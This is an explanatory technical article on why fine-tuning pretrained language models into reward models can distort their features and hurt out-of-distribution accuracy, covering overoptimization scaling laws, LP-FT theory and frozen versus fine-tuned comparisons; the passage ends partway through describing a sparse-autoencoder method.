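# Feature distortion in reward models fine-tuned from pretrained language models

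## What is a reward model, and how does it fail on unfamiliar text?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually build a reward model by adding a small scoring layer to a pretrained language model, then fine-tuning both on records of which of two responses someone preferred. Fine-tuning changes the vectors the language model uses to represent text. It may change them more for text that resembles the training data than for other text, so that a single scoring layer no longer works well for both. Researchers call this uneven change feature distortion.

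*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good human-written answers. Second, they collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The second step exists largely because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

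*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also includes generative reward models, which write their verdicts in words, and implicit reward models, which derive a reward from the probabilities that a language model gives to a response. Feature distortion is mainly a concern for reward models that output a single score, because they have a newly attached layer.

### From language model to reward model

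A language model has two parts (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). The backbone, normally a Transformer network, turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a vector called the hidden state. The output layer, also called the language-model head, multiplies that vector by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. To make the reward models for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues replaced the output layer with a layer that has a single output (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

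Common software still works this way. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the default is to take the hidden state at the last real token, ignoring any padding, and pass it through a small linear layer. A language model of this type reads from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole response. Writing φ(x, y) for that hidden state and η for the weights of the new layer, the score is

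r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y).

The new layer is called the reward head. In Mistral 7B the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so a linear head adds roughly 4,096 weights to a backbone of seven billion weights. The head usually starts from random numbers, while the backbone has already gone through pretraining and often instruction tuning.

Developers commonly train this assembly in one of two ways. In full fine-tuning, every parameter of the backbone and the head may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer parameters. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx, and training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at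 zero, so the backbone initially behaves exactly as it did before.

Although LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, it can still change the model's features, because the hidden states change once the matrix B moves away from zero. As the rank increases, LoRA approaches the flexibility of full fine-tuning.

### Training on comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response y_c that an annotator chose, and the response y_r that the annotator rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second response.

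To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer y_c to y_r at σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the user's choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The gradient on the score difference has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, so it is almost three times as large for the wrongly ordered pair (0.73 against 0.27). Equal scores would give a loss of log 2, about 0.69, the same as guessing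 at random.

Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Comparisons pin down only differences in reward, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

Liu and colleagues point out that if the backbone stays frozen, this procedure is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. But developers usually train the head and backbone together, so the features change while the head is still learning to use them.

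The winning answer in the PRISM pair was correct, but it was also much longer and more cautious than the losing one, so this comparison alone doesn't show why it won. A reward model could lower its loss by giving higher scores to correct answers or to longer ones. If nearly all the training pairs look like this one, both ways of scoring would produce a similar loss.

### Accuracy in and out of distribution

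A reward model's accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives about 50%. In-distribution (ID) accuracy uses held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy uses comparisons from a different source.

Sources differ in their prompts, responses and annotators. The prompts may be riddles in one source and programming questions in another. The responses come from different language models, whose outputs tend to differ in length and formatting. Annotators disagree among themselves, and in some datasets they are language models, which Zhong and colleagues describe as an increasingly common substitute for expensive human labels.

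Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a typical test in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained an ordinary reward model, built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2B, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. It scored 72.1% on held-out comparisons from the same collection, 73.4% on HHH-Alignment (a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), and 71.2% on human judgements of answers to the MT-Bench questions.

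Those figures can't rule out an OOD problem. Test sets differ in how hard their pairs are and how noisy their labels are (Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 30% of human preference labels are noise), so an OOD score may exceed an ID score for reasons unrelated to generalization. Comparing two reward models on the same OOD set is more informative. It also helps to break scores down by type of question. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the same kind of model scored 95.5% on the ordinary chat group and 38.0% on the group of harder chat comparisons. The second score is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had learned a cue that favors the wrong response on those pairs.

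### Optimizing against the score

When developers use a reward model to improve a language model, called the policy, they search for the policy's highest-scoring responses. This search changes the text the reward model has to score, whereas a test set stays fixed.

The simplest such search is best-of-n sampling: the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this shifts the policy's output by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new responses of the logarithm of how much more probable they are now than before. For best-of-n it has a closed form,

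KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking all the responses the policy might write by score, with u as a response's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random response, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which equals the expression above if there are no ties. It is 0.64 for n = 4 and about 5 for n = 405, the largest number that Yang and colleagues used. Reaching a KL of 10 takes about 60,000 responses per prompt.

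Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual algorithm in RLHF, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near text on which they trust the reward model. The penalty is a coefficient times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. With a coefficient of 0.1, a policy with a KL divergence of 5 must average more than 0.5 higher reward than the starting policy to score better after the penalty.

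### The proxy and the gold reward

It is hard to check whether a rising score means better responses, because this takes a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model with six billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

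The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed, levelled off and fell, which is the pattern called overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the early gain per unit of d, and β is how fast that gain shrinks as d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the peak would come at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, and the whole gain would be gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. The formula still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to results they had already seen.

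One riddle from their appendix gives a feel for the numbers. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy's best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times as high and its gold score was −0.34. (At 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so a single prompt follows the average curve only loosely.)

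Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α could stay constant while β shrank. More data also helped, though less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly beat guessing. Repeated training on the same comparisons did not make up for a lack of new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for a single pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

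The KL penalty helped less than its popularity suggests. In this setup it acted like early stopping, since the gold reward at any given KL divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. On this evidence, constraining the policy limits the damage from inaccurate reward scores but does not make the scores more accurate.

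Gao and colleagues also propose an explanation for why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then also selects for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. They therefore attribute the actual decline mainly to OOD failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length itself and continues to do so past the point where it helps.

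Later experiments do not settle what causes that failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts as a rough gold standard. These methods add no reward head, so a randomly initialized head cannot explain their overoptimization.

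*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the amount of comparison data affects best-of-n. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That term rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57.1%. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slowness of the growth is better established than its exact shape.

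This looks like evidence that missing data causes the shortfall, which is discouraging because each further gain requires many times more labels than the last. But Aouad and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of every proxy. If they had frozen some of the backbones, they could have tested whether part of the shortfall came from the training itself. Their theory can't settle this either, because it treats each response's reward as an independent random draw, which leaves almost no role for features.

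Yang and colleagues attribute some of a reward model's errors on new text to training, arguing that a randomly initialized head can distort the pretrained features beneath it. The right fix depends on whether the errors come from missing data or from this damage. If the comparisons never showed which cues matter on some new kind of text, developers need more varied comparisons. If the pretrained hidden states already held the needed information and fine-tuning distorted it, a gentler way of training could recover the accuracy without new labels.

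## Why might a newly attached reward head distort pretrained features?

The idea that a new output layer can damage the features beneath it comes from research on image classifiers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two training methods in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*: full fine-tuning and linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only a linear head on its features. Full fine-tuning usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy because it can adapt the features to the task, but Kumar and colleagues found that it often gives lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

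A new reward head may distort pretrained features because it starts with random numbers or zeros, so its first outputs are wrong. Gradient descent reduces the error by adjusting both the backbone and the head. This changes the features mainly for inputs like the training data, and the head ends up matching the changed features.

### Which features change

Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen in a network with two linear layers,

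f(x) = vᵀBx.

Here x is an input of d numbers, B is a matrix that turns it into k features, and v is the head. B represents the backbone, and Bx represents the hidden state. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained matrix B₀ and the initial head v₀.

For a training example with correct output y, let e = vᵀBx − y be the error. The gradients of the squared loss e² are

for B: 2e · vxᵀ

for v: 2e · Bx.

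Every update to B is therefore a multiple of vxᵀ. If a direction u is orthogonal to x, then xᵀu = 0, so the update doesn't change Bu. Updates from many examples are sums of terms of this form, so they leave the features unchanged along every direction orthogonal to all the training inputs.

The gradients also link the size of the head to the size of the features, because the update to B contains v and the update to v contains B. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its starting value throughout training. This property, known as balancedness, means that the head can't grow without the features growing too.

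### A worked example

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the backbone computes a single feature, so the head is one number. Pretraining has produced B₀ = (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output is twice that feature, or 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂. The pretrained feature is perfect, since a head of 2 gives the right output for every input. But the training inputs vary only in x₁, the familiar axis, and never in x₂, the new axis.

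Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and solves 0.6v = 1.2, which gives v = 2. This value is also correct on the new axis (0.8 × 2 = 1.6), although no training example covered that axis.

Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and updates both v and B. The second entry of B stays at 0.8 because no training input varies along the new axis. The first entry, b, grows together with the head. Balancedness keeps v² − |B|² at its starting value of −1, so v² − b² stays at −0.36. Training ends when vb = 1.2. These two equations give v ≈ 1.02 and b ≈ 1.18, so B ends at (1.18, 0.8). The network is now correct on the familiar axis, but on the new axis it predicts 1.02 × 0.8 = 0.81, about half the true value of 1.6. The training loss is zero, so the error can't be detected from the training data.

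Stopping training sooner would not help. The head rises steadily from 0 to 1.02, so the prediction on the new axis rises from 0 to 0.81 and is closest to 1.6 at the end.

The outcome depends on where the head starts:

| Starting head | Final head | Final B | Prediction on the new axis (truth: 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.00 | (−0.60, 0.8) | −1.60 |
| 0 | 1.02 | (1.18, 0.8) | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.25 | (0.96, 0.8) | 1.00 |
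| 2 | 2.00 | (0.60, 0.8) | 1.60 |

If the head starts at −2, training reverses the feature along the familiar axis and leaves the head negative, so predictions on the new axis have the wrong sign. If the head starts at 2, the error is already zero and training changes nothing. This suggests finding a good head by linear probing, then fine-tuning all the parameters from there. Kumar and colleagues call this procedure LP-FT. Other researchers had already used it, but not to improve OOD accuracy.

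### A lower bound on the error

The main theorem in the paper extends the example to many features. Let L be the mean squared error on OOD data. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√L ≥ √λ · [ (c/√k) · min(a, a²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

The quantities are:

- λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the OOD inputs. It is positive only if those inputs vary in every direction, including directions that the training data missed.
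- c, the cosine of the largest principal angle between the directions that B₀ responds to and the directions orthogonal to the training data. It is positive if every combination of pretrained features responds to something outside the training data.
- k, the number of features.
- w* = B*ᵀv*, the true rule, written as a product of ideal features B* and an ideal head v*.
- a, the alignment error of the starting head, with a² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|.
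- ε, the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones, after rotating them to match as closely as possible.

In the worked example, with OOD inputs that vary equally along both axes (λ = 1), c is 0.8, a is 4, ‖w*‖ is 2 and ε is 0. The right-hand side of the bound is 0.36, and the actual root error at the end of training is 0.79. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula indicates what the error depends on more reliably than how large it is. The bound can also miss large errors. For a starting head of −2, a is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing, although the root error is 3.2.

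The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at some point in training the OOD error is tiny. Features orthogonal to the training data have not changed, so the network can be right there only if its head is close to v*. Now multiply the balancedness equation by v* on both sides, which gives

(vᵀv*)² − (v₀ᵀv*)² = ‖Bᵀv*‖² − ‖B₀ᵀv*‖².

If v is close to v*, the left side has a magnitude of about a². If the whole network is also close to the true rule, Bᵀv* is close to w*. B₀ᵀv* is also close to w* because the pretrained features were good, so the right side is close to zero. The two sides can be equal only if a is close to zero, meaning that the head was well aligned from the start. In the worked example, raising the head from 0 to 2 would force b up to 2.09, and the network would predict 4.2 on the familiar axis instead of 1.2.

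Changing the scale of the random head doesn't avoid the problem. Kumar and colleagues show that if v₀ comes from a normal distribution, a is unlikely to be near zero, whatever the variance.

Kumar and colleagues also prove three results about linear probing and LP-FT. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower ID error, because no head on the frozen features can fit the data exactly. LP-FT has no OOD error at any point in training when the features are perfect. This last result is modest, since linear probing alone would do just as well in that case, and they could not prove an upper bound on LP-FT's error for imperfect features.

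### Ten image shifts

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten OOD datasets. In one, the networks trained on satellite images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe. In another, they trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Most of the networks were ResNet-50 models with several kinds of pretraining, and the ImageNet tests used a vision Transformer.

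| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data as closely as possible. The average gap was 6.9 points, but three datasets had gaps of 18 to 24 points and five others had gaps of 2.5 to 6 points. The largest gap was on the sketch dataset, where fine-tuning also had lower ID accuracy (84.5% against 89.4%). That dataset has only about 20,000 training images, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the loss.

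Early stopping recovered little of the difference between fine-tuning and linear probing. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's learning rate and stopping point by its accuracy on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test data, which developers can't do in practice. Fine-tuning still reached 61.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. This matches the theory, in which fine-tuning has a high OOD error throughout training.

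To test the mechanism, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each image. On Living-17, a dataset of animal pictures, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. The ID features moved farther, as predicted, and the difference is small but much larger than the measurement error. In the linear theory, features orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, whereas here the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. LP-FT shrank both distances by a factor of nearly 20 without making them proportionally more equal, so its advantage may come from moving the features less overall rather than more evenly.

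The theory also implies that fine-tuning can outperform linear probing when the pretrained features are poor. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a weaker pretrained network, and fine-tuning beat linear probing on OOD images by 71% to 66%. The same reversal would occur in the two-dimensional example if pretraining had produced B₀ = (0.3, 0.95). Linear probing would need a head of 4 to fit the training data and would predict 3.8 on the new axis. Fine-tuning from zero would predict 1.0, which is much closer to the true value of 1.6.

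### LP-FT in a language model

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the theory to networks that are not linear. They assumed that training changes the parameters so little that the outputs respond to them almost linearly. Under this assumption, after a single step on the whole training set, the change in the features of an input x is

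s · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀδᵢ.

Here s is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label of training example xᵢ and the predicted probabilities. K(x, xᵢ) is the neural tangent kernel of the features, which measures how much an update that changes the features of xᵢ also changes those of x. In the linear network, K depends only on the inner product of x and xᵢ, so it is zero for orthogonal inputs, as in Kumar and colleagues' proof.

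Linear probing reduces the feature change partly by making the errors δᵢ smaller. Tomihari and Sato found that it also does so by making the head much larger. In one of their experiments, the head's norm grew from about 1 to 120. A given change in the features then has a larger effect on the output, so the features need to change less to fit the data. A large head can also make a classifier overconfident, but dividing its outputs by a single constant corrects most of this.

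They tested these ideas on RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model. They trained it to classify the sentiment of 3,000 Amazon reviews, then evaluated it on three other sentiment datasets. The table shows accuracy and the average distance that training moved the features. The OOD (out-of-distribution) columns are averages over the three other datasets.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ID feature movement | OOD feature movement |
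|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 49.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 56.4 | 19.4 | 17.7 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 57.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 58.3 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 54.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

These results are much less favourable to the theory than the image results. Linear probing was worse than fine-tuning on all three OOD datasets. LP-FT cut feature movement by a factor of eight or more but raised average OOD accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. LoRA moved ID features considerably further than OOD features and still had the highest OOD average. Adding linear probing before LoRA nearly eliminated that imbalance but lowered accuracy on every OOD dataset.

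One likely reason is that RoBERTa's pretrained features were not good enough for this task. Linear probing trailed fine-tuning by almost six points even on Amazon reviews, so fine-tuning probably improved the features as well as disturbing them. How far the features move also doesn't show whether they got better or worse. Many reward models use much larger, instruction-tuned backbones, whose features may be closer to what the theory assumes.

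### From single examples to comparisons

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Tomihari and Sato analysed the pairwise loss used to train reward models. The derivation below extends the linear argument to that loss and is not a published result.

Let x_c be the input that represents a prompt with its chosen response, x_r the same prompt with its rejected response, and D = x_c − x_r the difference between them. The reward model gives the chosen response a probability p = σ(vᵀBD) of winning, and the loss is −log p. A gradient step with learning rate s then changes the parameters as follows:

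B changes by s(1 − p) · vDᵀ

v changes by s(1 − p) · BD.

On the first step, v is the random head v₀, so the hidden state of any input x moves by s(1 − p)(Dᵀx) · v₀. All hidden states therefore move along the same line, differing only in distance and sign. Training first encodes preference information along a direction that had no special meaning in the pretrained features. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the cosine between a random direction and any particular useful direction is typically about 1/64. If the head starts at zero, the first step changes only the head, and later changes to the backbone follow a direction learned from the data instead of a random one. The features can still be distorted, as they were in the worked example, where the head also started at zero.

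x_c and x_r enter the update only through their difference D, so anything the two responses share cancels and only their differences count as training directions. If the input is a list of numbers for the prompt followed by numbers for the response, the prompt part of D is always zero, and training never changes the part of B that acts on the prompt. A dataset may cover thousands of topics and still provide few training directions if its pairs differ mainly in length and politeness. In this model, distortion depends on whether test pairs differ in ways that the training pairs did not, so an unfamiliar prompt alone does not cause it.

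Balancedness still holds because the updates to v and B have the same coupled form as before, so the worked example gives the same result as it did with squared loss. Suppose each training pair differs by one unit along the familiar axis, and people choose the better response with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(1.2) = 0.77. With enough pairs, the loss is lowest when the score difference is 1.2. Gradient flow from a head of zero ends at v = 1.02 and B = (1.18, 0.8).

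This reward model still ranks pairs correctly if they differ only along the new axis, because the sign of the score difference is right, but it fails on trade-offs between the two axes. A response that is one unit better than its rival on the familiar axis and one unit worse on the new axis has a true reward 0.4 lower (1.2 − 1.6), but the fine-tuned model scores it 0.39 higher (1.2 − 0.81). Linear probing would rank the pair correctly. In practice, the familiar axis might be length and the new axis the correctness of a kind of code that never appeared in training. The fine-tuned model would then give length too much weight relative to correctness, even though the pretrained feature had combined them in the right proportion.

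If people always chose the better response in the training pairs, the loss would have no minimum. The head and b would keep growing throughout training while the other entry of B stayed at 0.8, so the familiar axis would gain more and more weight. The trade-off above flips once b passes 0.8. At that point the model gives the chosen response in a training pair only a 60% chance of being preferred, so the ranking can go wrong long before the model fits its training data closely.

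### What does not carry over

Kumar and colleagues' lower bound applies to squared error. It does not transfer directly to a reward model's accuracy, because the model can give badly scaled scores and still rank most pairs correctly. The example suggests that distortion would show up mainly in pairs where a familiar advantage competes with an unfamiliar one, so an average over all OOD pairs could hide it.

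Real backbones are also nonlinear. A Transformer uses the same parameters for every text, so an update that changes the hidden states for one text usually changes them for others too. Features therefore differ in how much they move, rather than dividing exactly into those that move and those that stay fixed. Under full fine-tuning, the measured differences were small in both the image network and RoBERTa.

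The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on all of B, so it does not directly cover LoRA. Tomihari and Sato proved that, in the linear network, LoRA's effect on the features at the start of training approximately matches that of full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor. The approximation improves as the rank rises. LoRA should therefore change the features in roughly the same directions as full fine-tuning, but it does not leave them exactly unchanged along directions orthogonal to the training data. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, departs further from the theory because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This breaks balancedness and lets features change along those orthogonal directions. It also means that a very small random head does not keep the first updates to the backbone small.

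The assumption of near-perfect pretrained features may matter most. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a small nonlinear network whose pretrained features are all correct but don't include one that the new task needs. Linear probing can't add the missing feature, so it fits head weights that partly compensate for its absence. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the feature, those weights have to change again, and the pretrained features change with them.

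In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, with 20 pretrained features and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well at first but ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. They measured distortion by fitting a new head and testing it on the pretraining task, which is more informative than distance because it ignores changes that a new head could undo. Two other methods kept distortion low and gave much better test results, though they needed more training. One used a much higher learning rate for the head than for the backbone, and the other penalized changes to the pretrained weights. On Living-17, however, Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT beat both a higher learning rate for the head and explicit regularization. Boursier and Flammarion's setup favours the penalty because every pretrained feature in it is already exactly right.

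How much pretrained features change during fine-tuning depends on the relative scale of the layers at the start, as well as on the random head. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived exact error formulas for another simple kind of linear network. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helped on tasks that needed only some of those features.

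The theory predicts that a reward model will do better on out-of-distribution comparisons with a frozen backbone than with a fine-tuned one when a linear head on the pretrained hidden states can already rank unfamiliar responses well.

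## Do fine-tuned reward models generalize worse than ones built on frozen features?

The direct way to test this prediction is to train two reward models on the same preference data, one with its backbone frozen, and score both on unfamiliar text. Yang and colleagues did this with Gemma 2B, using three training set sizes and two out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy in only one of the six cases, and the test set in that case was so small that chance could explain the result.

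### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones compared

The table gives accuracy in percent after training on pairs from Unified-Feedback.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
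| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen-feature model in distribution but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, a trade-off like the one Kumar and colleagues found with images. The two models tied on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model was ahead on all three tests, and with 400,000 its lead on each was larger. Yang and colleagues take the lower HHH-Alignment score at 8,000 pairs as evidence of distorted features. They argue that a large dataset outweighs the damage because the fine-tuned model has more trainable parameters to fit the data.

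HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparison pairs, so the frozen model's 3.7-point lead amounts to about eight pairs. A single score near 67% has a standard error of 3.2 points. Both models ranked the same pairs, so the uncertainty in the gap depends on how often they disagreed, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If they disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, or 44, the frozen model would have been right on 26 of these and the fine-tuned model on 18. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time. The gap would exceed two standard errors only if the models disagreed on fewer than 17 pairs.

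The ID gap at 8,000 pairs is much more secure. It rests on 8,000 test comparisons and is about five standard errors wide.

The fine-tuned model's lead over the frozen one grew with dataset size, and this trend is more informative than its single loss at 8,000 pairs. The lead went from −3.7 to 1.7 to 7.0 points on HHH-Alignment, and from 0.1 to 0.9 to 1.7 on MT-Bench. Every model made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so the largest run took 50,000 training steps and the smallest took 1,000. The backbone could move much further in the largest run, yet its OOD accuracy was higher on both tests, so movement alone can't explain the loss at 8,000 pairs. The linear theory allows for this pattern if the extra pairs differ in ways that the first 8,000 did not, since they would then train directions that the small dataset missed.

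The frozen model barely changed with more data, with an ID accuracy of 63.9% on 40,000 pairs and 63.8% on 400,000. This would be expected if its head could not extract everything the task needs from the features. The theory predicts a large advantage for frozen features only when those features are close to ideal, and here they apparently were not.

Several details complicate the comparison. The fine-tuned models used LoRA with a rank of 32, so the experiment doesn't cover full fine-tuning. The main text describes the frozen model's head as nonlinear, while the appendix describes the head of every baseline as linear, so the frozen and fine-tuned models may have differed in more than their backbones. All the models used the same learning rate, 0.00001, which is low for training a head alone. But undertraining probably explains little of the frozen model's low score, because its accuracy had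 stopped rising by 40,000 pairs. The published tables give one score per model and don't report variation across random seeds.

Yang and colleagues also did not test the frozen model on RewardBench. RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, on which the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, would have been a better test for distortion than an average over HHH-Alignment.

Even if the fine-tuned model reliably did worse at 8,000 pairs, overfitting could be the reason, since a model with millions of trainable parameters can overfit a small dataset however its head is initialized. Fitting a new head to the fine-tuned backbone, using comparisons from the OOD source, would help tell these explanations apart. If the new head did as well as one fitted in the same way to the pretrained backbone, the features would still hold the relevant information, and the original head would have failed to use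 it well. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a related test on reward models trained with a weaker model's labels. New linear heads, fitted on data from the original source, predicted preferences more accurately from the features of a model that had stayed close to its pretrained features than from those of an ordinary one, by 4.9 points on one unseen dataset and 0.9 on another.

### What a head can read from frozen features

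Gemma 2B's score of 64% could reflect the limits of its features or the way Yang and colleagues read them. Linear probes on other models suggest that the answer depends heavily on the dataset. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), probes on several model families reached about 75 to 80% on Nectar, a preference dataset, but only 58 to 62% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. In the same paper, probe accuracy mostly differed by less than three points between pretrained models and their preference-trained versions, so much of the preference information that a linear head can read was already in the pretrained models.

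The paper attributes the low HH-RLHF scores to noisy labels, because annotators agree only about 63% of the time on that dataset. But a model can score higher than that. If each annotator independently gave the majority's answer 75.5% of the time on every pair, two annotators would agree on 0.755² + 0.245², or 63%, of the pairs, while a model that always predicted the majority's answer would match 75.5% of the labels. If the annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the highest achievable score could be as low as 63%. The probes may therefore be close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

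The choice of layer also affects how well frozen features work. In a small Qwen model, probe accuracy peaked around layer 15, before the end of the network. A standard reward head reads the final hidden state, which pretraining has shaped for predicting the next token. With a frozen model, the head can miss preference information that is easier to read from an earlier layer, whereas fine-tuning can change the later layers to preserve it. This may explain part of the frozen model's deficit in Yang and colleagues' tests.

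Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, built frozen reward models from intermediate layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Their method has three steps:

1. For each dictionary direction, count how often it is active at the last token of chosen responses and of rejected ones.
2. Keep the 128 directions that most favour chosen responses and the 128 that most favour rejected ones.
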